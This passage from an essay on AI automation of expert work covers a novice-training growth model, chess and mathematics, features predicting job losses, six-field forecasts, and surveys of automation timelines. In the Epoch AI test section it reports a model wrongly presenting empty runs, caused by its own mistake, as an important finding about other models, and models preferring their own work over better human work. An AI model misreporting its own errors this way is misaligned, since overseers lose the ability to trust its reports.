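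This is an improvement at first. The profession completes 80 projects instead of 50, and each is more productive because machines do the routine tasks better than novices did. The top experts earn more, and moderately skilled experts can run their own projects. But more than a third of the novices now learn from people who would previously have taught nobody. In the next period, those novices pass on what they learned, so the best methods spread more slowly, and the slowdown compounds from one period to the next.

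In Ide's formula, output grows by a factor of *n*^θ per period, where *n* is the number of novices per expert and θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. In his illustration, θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation cuts *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. This lowers growth from about 30 percent per period to about 10 percent.

| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
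|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Output grows throughout, but it eventually falls behind what the profession would have produced without the machines. Since a period is the time it takes a novice to become an expert, the people who adopt the machines may have retired long before then. Whether adoption is a mistake overall depends on how much weight one gives to later generations.

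Novices would pay to work for the best experts, and in an ideal market their payments would preserve the most valuable training places. But they have no savings, and banks won't lend against knowledge that nobody can verify or repossess. They can pay only by accepting low wages, which can't fall below zero, and automation makes their work worth less to the expert. Ide thinks this helps explain why so many people compete for junior posts at elite firms. McKinsey, for example, accepts 0.6 percent of applicants, although its prestige and selection of talent surely contribute to that low rate.

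### Which assumptions drive the loss

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each expert can run only one project. If automation also reduces supervision enough for a top expert to run three, she may end up with more novices than before, and growth speeds up. New technology that creates more work for novices has the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

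The model also assumes that novices learn only from the expert they work for. This has some support in software, where Emanuel and colleagues (2026), cited by Ide, found that young engineers got more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked in the same building as experienced colleagues. The assumption is wrong in chess, because a child can learn from engines and from opponents all over the world.

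Mathematics is in between. Doctoral students learn tacit skills from their supervisors, but supervisors don't take them on mainly to do routine work. The number of students depends more on grants and the need for undergraduate teachers, so AI could take over the easy lemmas without sending anyone to a worse supervisor. Students might still miss the practice they used to get from those lemmas. Ide's basic model leaves out this loss.

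Finally, machines in the model take over only the novices' tasks, and experts' judgement is always necessary. If machines also learn to do the experts' part better, a weaker next generation of experts matters much less to customers.

### Whether unaided skill still matters

One view is that losing a skill to automation doesn't matter. Hardly anyone minds that engineers are worse at long division than the human computers were, because calculators do it for them. On this view, the right measure is what a person and a machine achieve together, and time spent keeping up an obsolete skill is wasted. Even Anthropic, in its account of the programming trial, expects the ability to write code from memory to matter less as AI tools spread.

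The opposite answer is that people need the skill to supervise the machine. Anthropic argues that programmers must be able to catch errors and guide AI systems where mistakes have serious consequences, and the AI users in the trial did worst at finding errors. People also need the skill when the machine is unavailable. Suppose doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate has fallen from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and that they reach 32 percent with AI. Patients as a group are then better off only if doctors use AI in more than about 62 percent of examinations, so a clinic that has it in one room out of three would miss more adenomas than before.

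The argument from supervision holds only while a person can still find mistakes that the machine misses. In correspondence chess, people now rarely improve on the engine's choice, and a player who overruled it would usually make things worse. Mathematics has partly reached that point, since a program can check a 17-million-line proof, which no person could do. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and that takes a good understanding of the subject. People probably can't acquire that understanding without ever having proved anything themselves.

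Chess tournaments ban engines because spectators and sponsors pay to see what a person can do alone, so unaided skill is what chess professionals sell. By contrast, a surgeon's patients or a programmer's customers will care about the expert's own skill only as long as it improves the result.

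## Which features of a field predict its losses

Häggström's distinction between demand for a result and demand for the performer belongs to an argument he published in August 2026, in which he asked whether mathematicians could take comfort from the survival of chess. Häggström thinks they mostly can't, for these reasons:

1. Organized chess survived superhuman machines because people want to play against people and watch people play.
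2. Society pays for mathematics mainly because it is useful elsewhere, for example to engineers and economists.
3. Those who use a mathematical result don't much care who produced it.
4. AI will produce better mathematics than people do, at a lower cost.
5. So society will have little reason to pay for human mathematics, which should fare worse than chess.

In his example, the engineers who design a bridge and the people who cross it want it to stay up, and an AI's calculation serves them just as well as a person's.

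### Testing the argument

Chess supports the first premise, since fans try to imagine what Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura is thinking and hardly care which engine beats which. But Häggström is judging chess as an activity, not as a source of income. He repeats a common estimate that fewer than a hundred players earn a decent living from prizes and appearance fees, and thinks several thousand more barely make a living from coaching and writing. By his estimate, orders of magnitude more people earn a good income from mathematics, so even if mathematics followed the example of chess perfectly, most mathematicians would have to find other work. In the late 1990s, long before AI was a threat, a teammate urged Häggström to train harder at chess, and he refused because mathematics, unlike chess, gave him a good salary.

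Teaching complicates the second premise, because it pays for many posts in mathematics and a machine that proves theorems doesn't directly reduce enrolment. But many students take mathematics courses to become engineers or economists. If AI does the mathematics in those jobs, fewer students may think the courses worth taking, which would affect departments some years later. Teaching is therefore probably more a reason to expect the outcome Häggström predicts to come later than a reason to reject his conclusion.

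Governments also fund pure research that has no obvious use. Etingof and Gerovitch think society has long valued such work for the knowledge itself, and will continue to when AI takes part. Häggström replies in a footnote that this funding would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole weren't so powerful in applications. Neither side gives figures. The discipline of history offers a rough test, since it has few practical applications and employers still advertise hundreds of jobs for historians each year. This suggests Häggström's "almost nothing" is probably too strong, although many of those jobs also depend on teaching.

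Some mathematicians would rather defend their subject as an art. Häggström doubts that this would persuade taxpayers, because they already object to subsidizing opera for a small audience, and often only specialists in one subfield can appreciate a beautiful new proof. Many countries do subsidize opera houses, but opera houses can also sell tickets to people with no training in singing.

The third premise is right about bridges but leaves out people who want to understand the mathematics. For Etingof and Gerovitch, the aim is to expand human knowledge, and proving more theorems is not enough. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes a "checklist model", which measures progress by how many famous problems have been solved, from a "generative encounter model", which treats mathematics as open-ended and tied to human purposes and experience. If the encounter model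 is right, a 17-million-line proof that nobody understands is not much progress yet.

But someone has to pay for the understanding. People who study what a machine has already worked out are in the position of students, who rarely earn a professor's salary. Kasirzadeh quotes the mathematical philosopher Logan Graves, who expects mathematicians to live first as priests and then as monks. Living that way might preserve understanding, but it doesn't suggest that there would be many salaried posts.

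Häggström also considers new roles for mathematicians, such as choosing problems for AI, teaching what it discovers and deciding which results belong in the canon. He thinks machines will probably learn to do these things better too, a reply he takes from Borretti's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*. Borretti calls such hopes "cope" and says the arguments for them would work about as well for botany. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually choose questions better than people do.

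The reply is strong against any role that depends on outdoing the machine, but weaker where the role needs a human being. A machine can't understand a theorem for someone else, and some students will always want a human teacher. But that teacher doesn't have to be an expert. If university students resemble the children who didn't open an AI reading program when no adult sat beside them, a department could give them company and encouragement by hiring tutors who have never proved a new theorem and cost much less than professors. The wish for human contact could then preserve jobs in mathematics departments, but not many of them for mathematicians.

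Häggström is probably right that people who earn their living from mathematical research have more to lose than chess players did. He wonders whether he and his colleagues will still have jobs in late 2028, but tenure, endowments and university budgets that change slowly make large job losses by then unlikely.

### Seven features

Of the seven features that seem to affect how experts fare, the best supported is whether buyers want only a result or want a person to perform. This made a difference even among people in the same occupation who faced the same machine. When sound film reached Washington, most musicians kept their jobs in theatres where the orchestra was part of the show, but hardly any did where it only accompanied the film. Correspondence chess is an exception. Its players presumably wanted human opponents as much as other chess players do, but nobody could stop them from using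 engines. Demand for a human helps only if the buyer can tell that a human did the work, which is easier for a concert audience watching a pianist than for someone reading a proof, who can't see who wrote it.

Elasticity of demand matters when people still do part of the work. Firms have only so many accounts to keep, which may be why accounting clerks lost jobs as software improved. Compositors lost work even though demand for typeset pages grew enormously, because customers set the pages themselves. A growing market for the product helps experts only if customers still need them to make it. The case for this feature relies more on theory than the case for the others, because none of the historical studies measured elasticity directly.

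Experts also do better if valuable tasks remain for them. Radiologists still carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and their pay has risen. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots or language models could do about 80 percent of American job tasks, weighted by working time, though robots could mostly do so only in limited settings. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack, as much of nursing does. But tasks that aren't automated can still pay badly, as the counting and stocking left to inventory clerks did. Young software developers don't fit this pattern well, because their occupation has kept valuable tasks but experienced people do them, and firms hire fewer beginners.

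A field is easier to automate when its work is easy to check, because developers can train a model on tasks that a program can grade. Buyers can also use a result without trusting whoever produced it. Mathematics is such a field, since Lean can check a proof that no person could read. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

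Translation is an exception. A client who can't read Japanese can't check a Japanese translation, but translators have lost work anyway. Many clients apparently don't bother to check when a mistake would do little harm, so how serious an error is may matter as much as how easy it is to find.

Licensing probably kept the number of London taxi drivers steady for about ten years after satellite navigation became common. Bans on AI legal advice, which Kapoor and colleagues mention, may protect lawyers in a similar way. Legal liability may also protect professionals, because clients and patients want someone they can hold responsible. But it may not protect many of them if one lawyer can sign off on as much work as ten used to draft. The contracts that helped projectionists when sound film arrived, however, could not protect them from digital projection.

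How quickly demand can shift depends partly on who pays. A client who buys one text can switch to a chatbot the same day, which probably explains why freelancers lost work so soon after ChatGPT's release. Universities move more slowly, and mathematicians' pay shows little sign yet of changing. But steady funding can also shrink for reasons mostly unrelated to AI, as NSF's new grants did in 2026.

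Sudden change is harder on people than gradual change. American theatre musicians lost half of their jobs within two years, and few of those displaced in Washington had returned to full-time musical work a year later. Professional Go is the exception, because machines overtook its players within about a year and the best Koreans still earned well afterwards. High prices can delay the adoption of a machine even when it works. Anthropic found that robots could do three quarters of physical tasks but were cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

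With seven features and about a dozen cases, it is easy to fit an explanation to outcomes that are already known. Anthropic drew on broader evidence to find that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in the jobs most exposed to robots than in others. But the workers in those exposed jobs were mostly lower-paid and less educated, so the result may not carry over to experts.

Some features matter more than others, so it makes sense to ask first whether buyers want a person to do the work, and then whether a machine can do all of it. If buyers want only the result and a machine can produce it alone, elastic demand no longer protects workers, and the other features mostly affect how long the decline takes.

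### Expectations for six fields

The table uses these features to predict each field's losses over the next several years, assuming people still do part of the work. The entries are judgements, and those for law and live performance are the least certain because they rest mostly on analogy.

| Field | Paid demand for experts | Public attention | Quality of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Falls further for ordinary texts; holds up better where mistakes are expensive | Little to lose, except for literary translators | Risks getting worse where people only correct machine drafts |
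| Software | Holds up for experienced developers; falls for beginners | Moves to AI models and the companies that make them | Better at first; may suffer later if beginners learn less |
| Law | Falls for routine drafting; holds up for court work and signed advice | Stays with people in trials and disputes | More thorough research, but less practice for junior lawyers |
| Medicine | Steady or rising overall; falls for doctors who only read images | AI gets credit for discoveries; patients still look to doctors | Better with the machine, possibly worse without it |
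| Academic science | Depends mainly on public budgets and student numbers; junior posts most at risk | Moves to machines for results that are easy to check | More papers and a worse average; the best work may improve |
| Live performance | Holds up for stars; weak where the music is only background | Stays with people | Steady or better, as in chess and Go |

In translation, nearly every feature predicts losses. Most clients want only the result, few ordinary texts require a licensed translator, and clients can switch to machine translation at once. A contract or a medical leaflet is different, because a mistranslated dose could kill someone and the publisher needs a person to be accountable for the text.

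Software development has many of the same weaknesses, since a program can test code and customers don't care who wrote it. The main difference is that developers still have to decide what to build. Demand may also be more elastic, because companies usually have a long list of software they want but can't afford.

Lawyers could gain from cheaper work if people who now go without legal help began to buy it. Where the law bans AI advice, prices stay higher and few of these people buy help, so the ban protects lawyers' existing work but may keep them from gaining new clients. Partners have less to fear than juniors, because a firm can have a machine write the first draft but still needs somebody to argue in court.

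Medicine has the strongest protection among the fields where people mainly want a result. Kapoor and colleagues give the example that AI may help find new drugs faster, but the drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. If AI produces a larger number of promising drugs, hospitals will need more doctors and nurses to run the trials, at least until somebody finds a faster way to test drugs. The Polish colonoscopy study is the reason for caution about quality, though it had no comparison group.

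Academic science is too varied for a single forecast. Automation will probably affect mathematicians and computer scientists before chemists, whose experiments take time and equipment that no proof checker can replace. In all these subjects, the wish for human understanding gives more protection to professors who teach than to postdocs on short research contracts.

Cinema musicians are probably a better guide than chess champions to what automation will do to live performance. An audience that buys tickets for a violinist wants to see her play, but a hotel that hires a pianist for its lobby may accept generated music. Performers who do both kinds of work could lose the background jobs that fund their concerts.

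### How long automation stays partial

Most of the table would change if machines could do the whole job. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggests in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that we can tell how close a field is to that point by asking how much output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. In every major sector the answer has always been 100 percent, because even machines such as combine harvesters need people to run them. She uses "adequacy" for the point where machines can first produce any output on their own. She suggests counting AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent.

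By this measure, routine chess analysis is fully automated, since engines could continue it unchanged without people. AI had become adequate at proving theorems by May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture on its own. Medicine probably still depends almost entirely on people.

One of the most informative tests for office work comes from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and tried to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

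In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65 percent of what Epoch expects of its staff, where 100 percent means a task is ready to automate. They stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of runs produced nothing. It then wrongly reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models, when its own basic mistake had caused them.

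The second round, in November, tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that judging quality is one of the valuable tasks still left to experts.

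Epoch is a small organization with high standards, and new employees normally get comments on a draft before anyone decides they have failed. The test may also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that machines learn to do well, its score covers only the tasks they still do poorly, and "no task automated" can remain true while less of the job is left for people.

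Scores can also rise quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose by 17 points in less than a month. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar rise on real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional in 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later did so in 15.8 percent. It still fell short in most projects, but it is older than the model that led Epoch's November test.

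Machines can greatly change a job before they can do it alone. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The work was still only partly automated, but an employer with a fixed amount of it would need only a little over half as many hours of human labour.

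### Forecasts of full automation

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expects full automation to take decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the survey, held in April and May. Full automation here means a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

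The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

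These dates are a poor guide for any one profession. The milestone covers every occupation, so the hardest one to automate determines the date, and translators or programmers could be fully automated many years earlier. The price condition means that replacement could also come later than the dates suggest, because a machine that costs five times as much as a lawyer would satisfy the definition, but few firms would replace a lawyer with it.

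The panel may also have been too cautious. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey ended nine days before OpenAI announced the Erdős result, so the panel had seen none of the famous proofs of 2026.

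Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a different reason to expect slow change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations change. On this view, a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital tests drugs or how a court hears a case. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

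Kapoor and colleagues' argument fits medicine and law much better than translation or mathematical proof. A client who wants a menu in English doesn't need a regulator's permission to use a chatbot, and OpenAI didn't have to wait for universities to reform before it released 700 solutions. Slow institutions also stop protecting jobs once they speed up, and Kapoor and colleagues want to reform them, for example by making drug testing faster. They also criticize people who treat existing professions as fixed.

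The case for faster change is that AI has often improved sooner than experts expected, and the newest models can each do many kinds of work. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, takes general intelligence to mean being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, though still uneven. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

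Fast progress would matter most in AI research, because AI that improves itself could speed up progress in all the other fields. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, says early evidence suggests that AI can't yet automate this work. Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers are consistent with that. But both tests used the models of 2026, and a year earlier AI would also have failed a similar test on famous open problems in mathematics.

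The range of plausible dates is therefore very wide. There is a serious possibility that machines will do nearly all of a translator's or programmer's work before a student who starts training now is 40. Full automation would leave translators and programmers with little to sell unless they charged less than the cost of the computing. Doctors and lawyers would depend on laws that require a human, and patients might campaign against those laws if human doctors made more mistakes than machines. Universities might still pay people to teach and to understand what machines have found, but probably far fewer than they now pay to do research.

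Performers would lose least to machines, since audiences already know that recordings can be flawless. But they could face more competition from people, because experts who can no longer sell their results might move into work where customers insist on a human, as Soviet players crowded into Western chess tournaments in the 1990s.
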